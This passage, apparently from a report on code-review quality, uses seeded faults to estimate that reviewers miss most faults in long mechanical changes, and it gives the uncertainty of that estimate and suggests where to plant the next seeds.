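The seeded faults show that reviewers missed most of the faults in long mechanical changes, and an approved long change was about ten times as likely to be faulty as an approved short one. The two would have looked equally safe in the reviewers' ordinary records, because reviewers found faults in almost the same share of each.

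The estimate for long mechanical changes is also uncertain. Finding nine of 30 seeds is consistent with a detection rate of about 15% to 49%, which would put the fault rate after approval between 0.9% and about 5%. The team would learn more by planting its next 30 seeds in long mechanical changes than by spreading them evenly across all four groups.
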